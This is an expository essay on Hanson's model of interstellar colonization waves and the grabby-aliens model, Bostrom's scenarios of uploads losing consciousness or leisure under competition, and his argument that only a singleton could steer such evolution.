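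Colonists also shouldn't launch while growth is still accelerating. If a colony grew at a constant rate, waiting twice as long would allow a flight twice as long, and the average speed would stay the same. If growth is speeding up, a longer wait allows a more than proportionally longer flight, so colonists do better to stay until growth slows. In the example, resources are growing by 10% a year when the colony first has enough for a seed and by 3.7% a year when it launches.

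Hanson cautiously applied this to people. If the earliest colonists behaved roughly like those at the front, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which had long been accelerating, began to slow.

Hanson takes a gene's-eye view of how colonists would regard risk. If the seeds sent out by a colony at the front survive or die independently, there is a 37% chance that none of the 22,000 survives, and only about one colony in a thousand would still have descendants at the front after a million years. Colonists who cared mainly about the survival of their own line might choose a slower, safer strategy.

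Hanson answered by considering the "gene" for the colonists' behaviour, using the word in the same broad sense as in his later reply to Bradbury. Many widely separated seeds carry copies of this gene. If 10,000 colonies share it, they will on average produce 10,000 successor colonies, give or take about 100, so the risk to any one seed hardly matters. Selection therefore favours colonists who maximize the expected number of surviving seeds, however often that leaves an individual colony with none. He made an exception for shared dangers, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with a wave coming the other way, which he did not model.

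### Colonists behind the front

Small differences in timing and luck will make some seeds drop back from the front. Since most of the colonized universe will eventually lie far behind it, Hanson was more interested in these stragglers than in the leaders. He describes their choices with a second equation, in which U(r, t) is the value to colonists of landing a seed at distance r from the origin at time t:

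U(r, t) = max G · Q(r + x, t + T) · U(r + x, t + T).

Q is the chance that an arriving seed finds an empty oasis. Colonists choose the length and timing of the flight, and the speed and hardness of their seeds, to maximize the expected number of successful landings multiplied by the value of each. The value of a landing comes entirely from the further landings it makes possible, so the equation has no term for the quality of life at the oasis.

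Far from its origin, the wave settles into a fixed shape that moves outward at speed w. The value of a landing then depends only on its position relative to the wave. With the numbers above, a landing today is worth as much as one a century from now and 21 light-years farther out. Hanson concludes that colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but discount returns that fall behind it. At the front in the example, landing a year later at the same place reduces a landing's value by 3.6%, and landing one light-year farther out at the same time raises it by 19%.

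(The example works only at the front. If mortality is exactly constant, seeds farther back would always rather fly on than land in a crowded region, so none would ever land. Hanson noticed this problem. Behind the front, the model makes sense only if seeds become more likely to die the longer they fly.)

Crowding changes behaviour gradually. Each generation stays longer at its oases than the one before and cares less about a small gain in position. As empty oases become scarce, seeds try poorer types of oasis and put more resources into finding out which are still free. On average, each generation is also larger than the last and further behind the front.

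There are limits to this slackening. The wave-speed equation puts a floor under the growth rate that colonists will tolerate,

(ln R)′ ≥ b·(ln A)′ · vw/(v − w),

where v is now the highest speed a seed can reach and b·(ln A)′ is the lowest death rate it can face. In the example the floor is 3.7% a year, which means doubling at least every 19 years. A colonist who shares the preferences of the front would not bother with a project that paid 1% a year, even if it would eventually yield a thousand times as much as everything else in the system.

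Some oases also stay empty. An oasis has finite resources, so a colony can launch only a limited number of seeds, and on average at least one of them has to reach a free oasis. If the richest oasis had the resources for a million seeds, and seeds were sent to random targets, at least one oasis in a million would stay empty. In a galaxy of 250 billion stars, that would leave 250,000. Seeds that could detect which oases were taken would leave fewer.

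All of this assumes that the stragglers still want what their ancestors at the front wanted. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, objected that once a colony has no hope of catching up, selection no longer acts on it, so it might do anything. Hanson compared such colonists to people trapped in a submarine on the seabed. Selection no longer acts on them either, but they behave as if they had a small chance of escape, because their ancestors survived by trying. The comparison explains the first few generations better than later ones. A lineage that remained behind for a million years would have time to acquire new habits, and those who settled down might outnumber those who kept launching seeds toward a front they could never reach.

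Hanson came closest to saying what the race would do to human values in the same mailing-list discussion. Hanson described the front as a very stable and "dumb" environment, where colonists must cope only with variations in the density of dead matter ahead of them. Creatures need to be adaptable when they live among other adapting creatures, and the leading seeds do not live among any. Large seeds could carry extra information with little disadvantage, but if seeds were small, selection might remove features that require a lot of resources, such as sexual reproduction and "a memory of human desires". The 1998 paper has no equation for this effect. Whether Hanson's remark is right depends on how much such a memory weighs compared with the rest of the seed, which nobody had estimated.

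### A wildfire and what it would leave behind

Hanson compared the colonization wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling of the cosmic commons, the unclaimed resources of space, and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A rare surviving sapling, which could be Earth, would then be in a large, quiet region with few competitors.

The kindling is whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. Hanson explained that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a wave might leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Perhaps an earlier wave used up something even better than comets, so nobody sees it now.

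The model offered a new explanation for the apparent absence of aliens. Astronomers had studied 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Earlier writers who expected colonists to use up everything in their path had to conclude that none had come. Hanson replied that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to interest colonists racing to the frontier. Few colonists would remain nearby, and those who did would be trying to leave and would have no obvious reason to send signals to Earth.

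Hanson also listed things that astronomers could look for. There should be a wall of activity, perhaps very far away, where the colonization front is now. If physicists can work out which natural resources would support the fastest growth, those resources should be scarcer nearby than ordinary physical processes would leave them. There should be garbage where those resources used to be, possibly including abandoned mines and launchers, since the colonists had no reason to hide it. Seeds that died in flight might have left remains, and their engines might have left exhaust.

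These predictions are hard to test. The wall could be too distant or too faint to see, good recycling would leave little garbage, and no one can say which fast-growth resources are missing without knowing the best possible technology. The model's main success is predicting a quiet sky, but the sky would also be quiet if there had never been any colonists. Hanson acknowledged that nothing in the sky is puzzling if expanding civilizations are extremely rare.

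### Grabby aliens

His later work takes that possibility more seriously. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. They wanted to explain why humans appeared so early. If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them all rises with the nth power of the time available. With n = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should therefore arise much later than now, on planets that last longer than Earth, unless something prevents it. Grabby civilizations would prevent it by filling the universe first, so other advanced life would have to arise before then.

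The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues estimated from observation. They took the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilizations appear from the date of humanity's arrival. They inferred that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen one. A slowly expanding civilization would be visible long before it arrived, as a patch in the sky much larger than the full Moon. If civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, they already control most places from which they could be seen, so newcomers like humans will usually see nothing. Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilizations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

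In 2021, Hanson and colleagues cited the 1998 paper, as a preprint, for the point that colonists advance by stopping at local resources and building up before they move on. Hanson had derived the wave's speed and the colonists' preferences from technology and selection, whereas the 2021 paper treated speed as a number to estimate and did not address what the colonists wanted. The 1998 wave also leaves behind a quiet region in which a place like Earth could go unnoticed. In the 2021 model, "grabby" civilizations stay and change their region so clearly that anyone inside would know, which implies that none has reached Earth.

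The two models also differ on speed. Hanson and colleagues' analysis of the empty sky strongly disfavours visible waves slower than about a third of the speed of light, and the wave in the example moves at 0.212c. This inference fails if colonized regions look only slightly different from others. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders in the sky, and the speed could be lower.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) applies this possibility to machine civilizations that are hard to detect. It argues that the absence of a visible frontier is evidence against loud civilizations but does not rule out quiet machine expansion, and it recommends searching for alien artifacts, for instance in images of the Moon. The mines, launchers and dead seeds in Hanson's model would be suitable targets.

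### Slower waves and other gaps

In his conclusion, Hanson wrote that perhaps the most serious omission from his model was slower waves of colonists, who could follow the first wave and use what it ignored. They might come from the same home star, or descend from colonists at the front whose preferences had changed, and they could have very different values. He calculated that a second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would fill about half as much volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Much slower waves would leave most of the region as quiet as he had predicted.

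The worked example suggests this gap is large. Colonists who diverted 90% of their resources to other ends still travelled at 87% of the maximum speed. If they set out at the same time as the leaders and found equally good resources, they would reach 66% of the volume. A second wave would probably find poorer resources and move more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on functions nobody had estimated.

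Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, had raised the problem with Hanson within two weeks of the announcement. He argued that mutation would turn some pioneers into "squatters" who stayed, and that other squatters would follow the pioneers anyway. He said a single squatter could fill a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and its works would become visible around a star within 100 to 1,000 years. Hanson replied that this sounded plausible but that he hadn't modelled it and wasn't sure how much such beings would mutate. A year later he accepted that there might be a third and a fourth wave, and that life which stays would eventually fill everything, though he said it might take longer than people thought. This weakens his explanation for the quiet sky, which now requires the first wave to have passed so recently that the later ones haven't caught up.

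Hanson listed other omissions. Space is not uniform, because dust gathers around galaxies. Colonists left far behind might coordinate, enforce property rights among themselves or drift away from their ancestors' preferences. He also thought the beginning of the process needed more work, especially the question of when colonists should leave if they want their descendants to stay competitive. To answer that, the model would need to include improving technology and colonists few enough to fear losing everything at once.

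## Bostrom's 2004 scenarios of lost consciousness and lost leisure

Hanson's colonists shed whatever slows them down because they are racing one another across space. Bostrom described two ways that competition for work among uploads and other software could cause a similar loss without such a race. In the first, minds break up into specialized parts until perhaps nobody is conscious any more. In the second, minds stay whole and conscious but do nothing except work.

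A draft of Bostrom's paper circulated in May 2001. He thanked Hanson and Wei Dai for their comments; the two had argued with each other about the colonization model. The paper came out in 2004 in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection marking 200 years since Kant's death and 50 since Turing's. The text on Bostrom's website is a later revision, with references up to 2009.

Bostrom had already outlined the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classified the disasters that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it might become. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches a posthuman stage. In a "shriek", it reaches one that realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, for instance because a single upload has taken over and shaped the world to its own taste. In a "whimper", a posthuman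 civilization arises but changes "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have vanished or survive at a tiny fraction of what was possible.

Bostrom listed two whimpers, apart from a catch-all for unforeseen ones. One was conquest by aliens, which he thought people could safely leave to future generations. He headed the other "Our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development" and mentioned Hanson's colonization race as a related scenario. He argued that this second whimper deserved early attention, even though it might take a long time, because near-term choices could lead civilization toward it. Once a colonization race or such an evolutionary process had started, stopping it might be impossible.

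An appendix to the 2002 paper sets out the reasoning in eleven steps, which Bostrom offered as a suggestive story rather than a proof. In one step, he gives a reason to expect rapid change even without fast copying. Minds that can foresee which traits will win could adopt those traits at once, so values could disappear before anyone had died out or fallen behind.

### The Panglossian view

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued against an optimism about evolution that he called the "Panglossian view", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, the record so far suggests that biological, cultural and technological evolution will probably keep leading in good directions. Bostrom granted that the record is impressive and was willing to call it progress. Unconscious replicators gave rise to animals with minds, language and reason, and the last few centuries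 have brought longer lives, more knowledge and far higher productivity. But he argued that some of this progress may have been luck, and that even an inevitable trend can end.

Life's long run of success on Earth tells humans little about whether life's prospects are generally good or their ancestors were lucky. Suppose life begins on a million planets but dies out on 99.9% of them before anyone evolves who can wonder about their origins. Observers would then exist on only 1,000 planets, and all of them would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors. If life had instead succeeded on 90% of the planets, there would be observers on 900,000, and they would see the same thing. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

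One might reply that observers are 900 times as common if life usually succeeds, so the fact that humans exist favours that hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in this way, and Bostrom described the field in 2002 as methodologically very complex. The details of the record, such as the timing of the major steps in evolution, may also be more informative than the bare fact of success. Hanson had written about that timing in the 1990s, long before he used hard steps in the grabby aliens model. Bostrom cited that work but did not pursue the question.

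The selection effect also applies only to the period before observers existed. People could ask where they came from long before they had railways or antibiotics, so it does much less to explain away the progress of recent centuries. Against that recent evidence, Bostrom needs the argument that a good trend may not last, and he devoted the rest of the paper to it. He set aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler, and asked whether evolution could keep producing ever more complex and capable things while everything people care about disappeared.

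### The Mindless Outsourcers

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, selection acts on whole minds that all remain recognizably human. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario has no such restriction, so selection can act on parts of minds.

The scenario begins when some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI improve until engineers can isolate an uploaded mind's separate faculties, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. The modules might need training before they could communicate. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the others, which makes them more productive and puts pressure on the rest to conform. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specializing in translation between them.

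Uploads then start to hire specialist modules for tasks they used to do themselves. One gives up its knowledge of arithmetic because it can buy time on a module whenever it has accounts to do. It pays a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hands over its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets to achieve them. Some uploads prefer to keep their faculties and do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient than their competitors, so they lose out over time.

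An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an upload costs $1,000 a year to run, including $200 for its language faculty, which it uses a tenth of the time. A tenth of a shared language module would cost $20. If hiring the module and exchanging signals with it adds another $30, the upload's costs fall to $850. In an economy where free copying has already driven wages down to the cost of hardware, wages then fall to $850 too, and an upload that keeps its own language faculty can no longer pay its bills. Human minds could disappear this way without anyone deciding to abolish them, because each upload is only making a sensible purchase.

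Bostrom cites an earlier and much more cheerful account of minds that rent their abilities, Chislenko's 1996 essay *Networking in the Mind Age*. Chislenko imagined robots that store only the knowledge they use often or might need urgently, and get the rest from a network. A robot that hears a joke in ancient Greek forwards the sound to a linguistics expert, and receives the meaning and a witty reply before it finishes its polite chuckle. Chislenko expected shared processing to be cheaper by several orders of magnitude, which would make networking "an imperative rather than a matter of taste". He thought the ordinary idea of a single self would not apply to such robots, and that human cultures might leave no working successors. None of this troubled him much, and he expected the bravest people to join in.

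The scenario requires standardized mental modules, which Bostrom concedes might not be workable. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to fit it, and both may have to fit the executive module. In that case, the most efficient unit could be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. In the example above, hiring an outside module stops being worthwhile once the extra cost of dealing with it passes $180. Economists have studied the same trade-off since 1937, when Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because buying everything on the market has its own costs. Bostrom mentions this literature as relevant background but does not apply it.

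Bostrom saw no strong reason to expect the best design to be a human-sized mind. Brains evolved under constraints, such as the inability to copy a single faculty or to link two brains through a high-bandwidth connection. Once those limits are gone, the best design may be single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds as complex as a human's but built on a different plan. This is a fair argument against being sure that human-type minds would survive, but it doesn't show how likely they are to disappear. That depends on how the resources saved by specialization compare with those used for coordination.

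### A rich society with nobody in it

Whether this would be a bad outcome depends on what replaces the human-type minds. Bostrom considered how people value existing things at higher and lower levels of organization. Corporations and nation states are more complex than the people in them, yet most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel. They value it for what it does for people and will close it without remorse if it serves nobody. Small components get no more consideration. Deleting a piece of code is not wrong, and a surgeon who removes the part of a brain that causes epileptic seizures harms no one if the rest then works better. Bostrom thought most people would care about an alien structure as complex as a human brain only if it could have experiences.

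A society could have enormous wealth and structures far smarter and more intricate than anything on Earth today, yet contain no beings whose welfare matters. Bostrom described such a society as, in a sense, uninhabited. The problem would be that its machines lacked consciousness, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

The scenario's main weakness is that Bostrom explains why uploads might outsource but doesn't identify the point at which consciousness would disappear. An upload that hires an arithmetic module seems no less conscious than a person with a calculator. Handing decisions to an executive module is more worrying because it replaces the upload's own deliberation, but a module taken from a conscious upload might keep some experience of its own. A colony of modules might also have experiences that no single module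 has. Chislenko suggested that many distributed systems arguably have some reflective consciousness already, since a computer network can store more information about its own condition than a person has about the workings of their mind. Storing such information is self-monitoring, which may or may not involve feeling anything. Bostrom's comparison with corporations doesn't settle the question either, because it relies on what people generally assume about corporations. Later writers have looked further into whether consciousness is a competitive disadvantage at all.

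*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaces the whimpers with a new classification. It lists the uninhabited future as an example of "unconsummated realization", in which a civilization develops mature technology but fails to use it well. In that example, people build machines without consciousness and let them take over, which could happen by mistake and without any competition. Bostrom put evolutionary competition among machine intelligences under "ephemeral realization", along with colonization races. In these cases things go well at first, but the good state cannot last, for instance because humanity has split into rival factions that can never reunite.

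### All work and no fun

Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, assumes only that enjoyable activities take time or resources that a competitor could use more productively. It requires no separable modules and no theory of consciousness. His examples include humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. People enjoy these things for their own sake, and arguably they give human life much of its meaning.

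Humans have tastes like these because they helped their ancestors. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that play must once have been productive in the evolutionary sense, or it would not have evolved. But the same activities are not guaranteed to remain useful. Future competition might instead favor "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", drab and repetitive work that improves some measure of economic output in its eighth decimal place.

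Hanson's uploads keep any leisure that makes them more productive, so he and Bostrom could agree on the mechanism and still expect different amounts of fun. The amount depends largely on what kind of rest workers need. An evening with friends restores a tired human, but uploads would lose such evenings if ten minutes of some artificial treatment restored them just as well.

Bostrom argues that even if the workers were conscious, their world would be "radically impoverished" in the qualities that give life value, though he does not say they would suffer. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could disagree if selection had produced workers who loved their work. To call that future a disaster, one has to think either that love, art and friendship are worth more than the pleasure they bring, or that selection could never make such work as enjoyable as they are. Hanson and Scott Alexander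 disagree on the same point about the workaholic uploads of *The Age of Em*.

In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an essay for general readers in the World Economic Forum's annual publication, Bostrom (2006) warned that evolution could eliminate intelligence as well as consciousness and playfulness, since no biological law makes valuable traits increase. This went further than the 2004 scenarios, which assume that intelligent organization continues. Hanson's remark that the front of a colonization wave would be a "dumb" environment suggests that intelligent organization might not continue there.

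### Play and art as signals

An obvious objection to the drudgery scenario is that evolution has had plenty of time to remove dancing, joking and showing off, and it hasn't. Modern conditions can't explain why these behaviors persist, because people behaved this way in the Pleistocene, and other animals put on extravagant displays too.

The usual explanation is that such behaviour works as a hard-to-fake signal. Suppose a long tail attracts enough mates to give a peacock 20% more offspring if he survives. If carrying it reduces a strong bird's chance of surviving by 5% and a weak bird's by 40%, a strong bird can expect 14% more offspring and a weak one 28% fewer. Only strong birds then grow long tails, so peahens can rely on a long tail as a sign of strength. People can use display to advertise wealth, fitness, powerful allies or a willingness to fight. Bostrom quotes a paper on the absence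 of aliens in which Eric Kansa extended the idea from animal mating contests to nations that land people on the Moon. Perhaps posthumans would keep making art, or even stay conscious, because doing so proved something about them to others.

Kansa's paper was part of a journal symposium in June 2002. Technotranscendence (2002), a pseudonymous subscriber to the Extropians list, found it interesting but admitted being suspicious of evolutionary explanations in general. Bostrom accepted that display evolved as signalling, but doubted that it would stay useful or that it would take a form worth having.

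Many of nature's extravagant displays exist to attract mates. Uploads can copy themselves without mates, so they would not need displays for that purpose, but they would still want to impress employers, allies and rivals.

Bostrom expected them to find something cheaper for those purposes. Professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements and ownership certificates than to designer suits and Rolex watches. In future, an auditing firm might inspect a client directly and certify that it has the qualities it claims. Such a certificate would still be expensive to fake, which would make it reliable, but an honest client could get one for much less than a flamboyant display would cost.

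Research on signalling has since moved in Bostrom's direction. The peacock is the standard illustration of Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are costly. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reviewed its history and called it erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then gave a general mathematical treatment. In their model, one animal signals in order to obtain some amount z of a resource, and another decides how much to hand over. Call the amount that is best for the giver ẑ. Let B(z) be the signaller's benefit from receiving z, and T(z) the effect on its fitness of sending the signal that obtains z. When the two effects simply add up, the signaller does best to be honest if B + T reaches its maximum at ẑ, which requires

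B′(ẑ) + T′(ẑ) = 0,

with the sum falling away on either side. In words, exaggerating slightly must cost as much as it gains, and exaggerating more must cost more than it gains. The value of T(ẑ), which is the signal's effect on an honest signaller's fitness, does not appear in the condition. It can be a heavy cost, nothing at all or even a benefit, in which case the signal is good for the sender regardless of how anyone responds.

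In the peacock example, too, the 40% penalty deters weak birds, while the 5% penalty on strong birds contributes nothing to honesty. Számadó and colleagues conclude that signals should be expected to be efficient, not wasteful. This weakens the hope that art will survive because it uses a lot of resources. Some kinds of play might still survive because they use almost none of an honest signaller's resources.

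Even costly signals are not necessarily worth preserving. Bostrom's examples include fashion trends, the posturing that leads to gang violence, and the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. He wrote that a future signal might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

Bostrom admitted that the hope was hard to rule out, and meant these replies only to make people less confident of it. The hope looks weaker for consciousness than for art. Others can hear a song, but consciousness can serve as a signal of its owner's abilities only if others can detect it and an unconscious competitor could not behave the same way.

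### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their competitors are fitness-maximizers, which give up anything that does not help them multiply or gain resources. Fitness-maximizers can "outcompete" eudaemonic agents in two ways. They can gradually take over everything the eudaemonic agents own until the latter die out, as usually happens when one type of organism outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents can live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling, as it did for the settlers who grew at 4% a year beside neighbours growing at 5%.

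Bostrom doubted that the eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever against more efficient rivals, but he considered the outcome a disaster even if they could. The fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have used for something better. Strict property rights would protect only what already had an owner, and almost everything in space has none. Citing Hanson's colonization model, Bostrom argued that the more efficient agents would reach it first.

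Bostrom's 2013 estimates give an idea of how much could be lost. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 more human lives could be lived there. He estimated that software minds using the resources of the accessible universe could achieve the equivalent of at least 10^52 lives. Eudaemonic agents who kept Earth perfectly safe, but lived there as biological humans and lost everything else, would realize about one part in 10^36 of that.

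In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a mere decline in relative share "may or may not" count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. He judges such a decline more harshly in the 2004 paper, but elsewhere in it he makes clear that he cares more about eudaemonic agents having as many resources as possible in total. Others could help with that. If unconscious robots made the economy ten times as large and eudaemonic agents ended up with a fifth of it, they would own twice as much as when they had everything. A shrinking share is a disaster when the fitness-maximizers use up things the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had.

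How bad such a future would be also depends on whether good lives that never happen count as a loss. In the 2013 paper Bostrom assumed, for simplicity, that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject this, and might see nothing terrible in a small, secure population surrounded by machines. Bostrom argued that losing the rest of the universe would still shorten the lives of those who already exist, because a software mind has no natural lifespan and the amount of life it can have is proportional to the resources it controls.

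### How much Bostrom claimed

Bostrom offered these scenarios to undermine confidence in the Panglossian view, and he said explicitly that he was not predicting either one. He argued that a more agnostic attitude fits the evidence better. The scenarios come true by default only if future conditions reward outsourcing or ceaseless work, and he saw no strong reason to believe they will or won't.

The paper's modest claim is hard to refute. One coherent story in which progress goes wrong is enough to cast doubt on the belief that it can't, and the objections about coordination costs, productive leisure and signalling don't show that the story is impossible. But the paper gives little help in deciding how worried to be, because a reader who put the chance of such a future at 5% and one who put it at 60% could both accept all its arguments.

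In 2002 he had made a slightly stronger claim, writing that this kind of whimper appeared to have "significant probability" and should be "a weighty concern" in long-term strategy. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%, but he did not say how much of that risk he attributed to evolution.

Bostrom's strongest claim in 2004 was that if evolution does lead towards one of these futures by default, people can avoid lasting disaster only by taking control of it. He argued that this would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

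## Bostrom's case that only a single world order could steer evolution

Bostrom asked what people could do if they foresaw that evolution would by default lead to one of his two scenarios. Some might let it happen, perhaps feeling that whoever wins such a contest deserves the world's resources. Bostrom answered that a germ that killed every mammal would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be good. Others might conclude that evolutionary theory makes the loss inevitable, but the theory only predicts which types will spread under given conditions, and Bostrom saw no principle that prevents people from changing those conditions.

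His case for a singleton has six steps:

1. Left alone, selection will favour agents that give up consciousness or leisure.
2. People can avoid this only by keeping such agents from arising, or by changing conditions so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some niche.
3. Nobody can reliably keep them from arising at an acceptable price.
4. Changing the conditions costs economic output.
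5. A power that bears this cost while its rivals don't will fall behind them.
6. Therefore only a power without rivals can bear it indefinitely.

Bostrom assumes step 1 for the sake of argument and defends the others.

### Why accurate copying is not enough

Software can copy itself far more accurately than DNA. The simplest error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes the majority value, so a bit is wrong only if at least two copies are. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of a wrong bit falls to about three in a trillion. An upload could also check a copy against the original several times before running it. For tiny self-copying machines, Bostrom suggested encrypting the control system, so that a random change would almost certainly wreck the machine instead of producing a working variant.

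These methods stop mutation, but new kinds of agent can arise in other ways. Uploads that exchange modules or add new mental abilities may behave in ways nobody predicted. Even a perfect copy can, as it grows up and learns, come across a persuasive idea that turns it into a fitness-maximizer. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experimentation and social change, and Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

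Bostrom suggested that an upload worried about its own values could make a copy of itself before making changes, and give the copy the authority to undo them within a set time if it thought they were for the worse. But this protects only uploads that want to keep their values.

Bostrom was certain that some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure to multiply faster. If they were one in a million and their numbers grew by 5% a year while everyone else's grew by 4%, they would be half the population after about 1,400 years, even if no new variant ever appeared. Bostrom could see no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. He therefore kept prevention only as a supplement, for cases where the harm is clear and prevention has few drawbacks, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human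 values.

### Changing what is fit

In a society, the environment that determines fitness includes laws, institutions and other people's attitudes. Bostrom proposed arranging these so that eudaemonic agents do well. He rejected calling this helping the weak, since who counts as strong depends partly on how a society is set up.

Eudaemonic agents would not need an advantage everywhere, since productive robots could make them better off. Only competitors that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic life pose a danger.

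Banning outsourcing would be the crudest policy, and an expensive one, because in Bostrom's scenario outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He preferred to tax it and subsidize minds that keep their faculties. People would then outsource only where the gain exceeded the tax, and the government could set the rate high enough for the eudaemonic type to thrive.

This could work for the two types of settlers who start with equal holdings and grow at 5% and 4% a year. Each year the government takes 0.5% of the fast growers' holdings and gives it to the slow growers. Both types then grow at 4.5%, so each keeps half of the total while the policy lasts. After 500 years the economy is only about a sixth as large as it would have been without the transfer, but the slow growers own twelve times as much as they would have.

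An economist might ask why this needs a government. People can balance investment and consumption for themselves, so nobody sees a special need to tax investment to make them consume more. Similarly, people who value eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on living them. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that such private spending would be enough.

One is theft. Fitness-maximizers might seize property in a coup, take it in a series of small raids, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained because they are less productive.

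Values may also drift. If 0.1% of eudaemonic agents' wealth passed each year to owners with other values and none came back, 37% of their original share would remain after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000, even if both groups' wealth grew equally fast. Eudaemonic agents would keep their share only if at least as much wealth flowed back.

The last reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $1,000 to ensure that eudaemonic life survives, and that a fund of $100 million would be enough. If everybody gave $100, everybody would be $900 better off. But if one person's $100 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that person gets just a tenth of a cent's worth of benefit from giving it. So each person spends the money on something else, and the eudaemonic type dies out even though they all wanted it to survive.

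### Alliances that bind their members forever

Bostrom then digressed to examine theft more closely. The less efficient kind of organism usually dies out in such a struggle, but he thought less efficient intelligent agents might survive because they can form alliances, which need not divide neatly between eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers.

Advanced minds might join an alliance permanently, using mind scans to prove their loyalty and other technology to fix their motives. If war broke out, rival coalitions would compete to recruit uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the winning side. Those terms would protect them permanently, because their allies could not betray them later.

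This would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach safety. The agents would spend heavily on weapons and guards and lose the gains from cooperation, and those who joined the losing side might not survive. Somebody might also use a weapon that killed everyone. Bostrom argued that the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, since it would have no outside rivals and could enforce basic laws on all its members. People could get the same result with less waste by creating a singleton directly.

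### Why a local power falls behind

Suppose one of two equally rich powers adopts the transfer described above and grows at 4.5% a year. Its rival consists entirely of fast growers, taxes nobody and grows at 5%. By the same formula as before, the taxed power's share of world wealth falls from half to 7.6% in 500 years and to 0.7% in 1,000.

Without the transfer, that power would still hold about a third of the world's wealth after 500 years, but its fast growers would own nearly all of that share. Its slow growers would have 0.2% of the world total, compared with 3.8% under the transfer. The transfer therefore helps slow growers for a long time but cannot stop their decline. Bostrom writes that "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", among powers instead of individuals.

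Bostrom added that these long-run effects could arrive quite quickly. If the growth rates in the example applied to each month, as they might among uploads, the fall to 7.6% would take about 42 years. Powers that foresaw this decline might also drop their eudaemonic policies before any rival overtook them.

But like the slower settler, the taxed power has lost only relative position. Its citizens become worse off in absolute terms if rivals attack, resources run out, or faster powers take unclaimed resources the citizens would have used. All three are plausible over long periods, but the example alone doesn't establish any of them.

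### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to ever affect one another.

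The definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and a superintelligent machine. Such a machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A singleton could also have no central office. If all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, they would form one. A moral code requiring its followers to favour one another would also form one, once enough people followed it that everyone else gained by joining.

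The broad definition of a singleton makes the argument easier to accept but less informative. A singleton is more or less any arrangement that solves the world's coordination problems and keeps them solved. If controlling evolution is a coordination problem, then almost by definition only a singleton can do it.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and he expected surveillance and lie detection to make further integration easier, though strong encryption might hinder it. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might persuade people to integrate further.

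### Control across space

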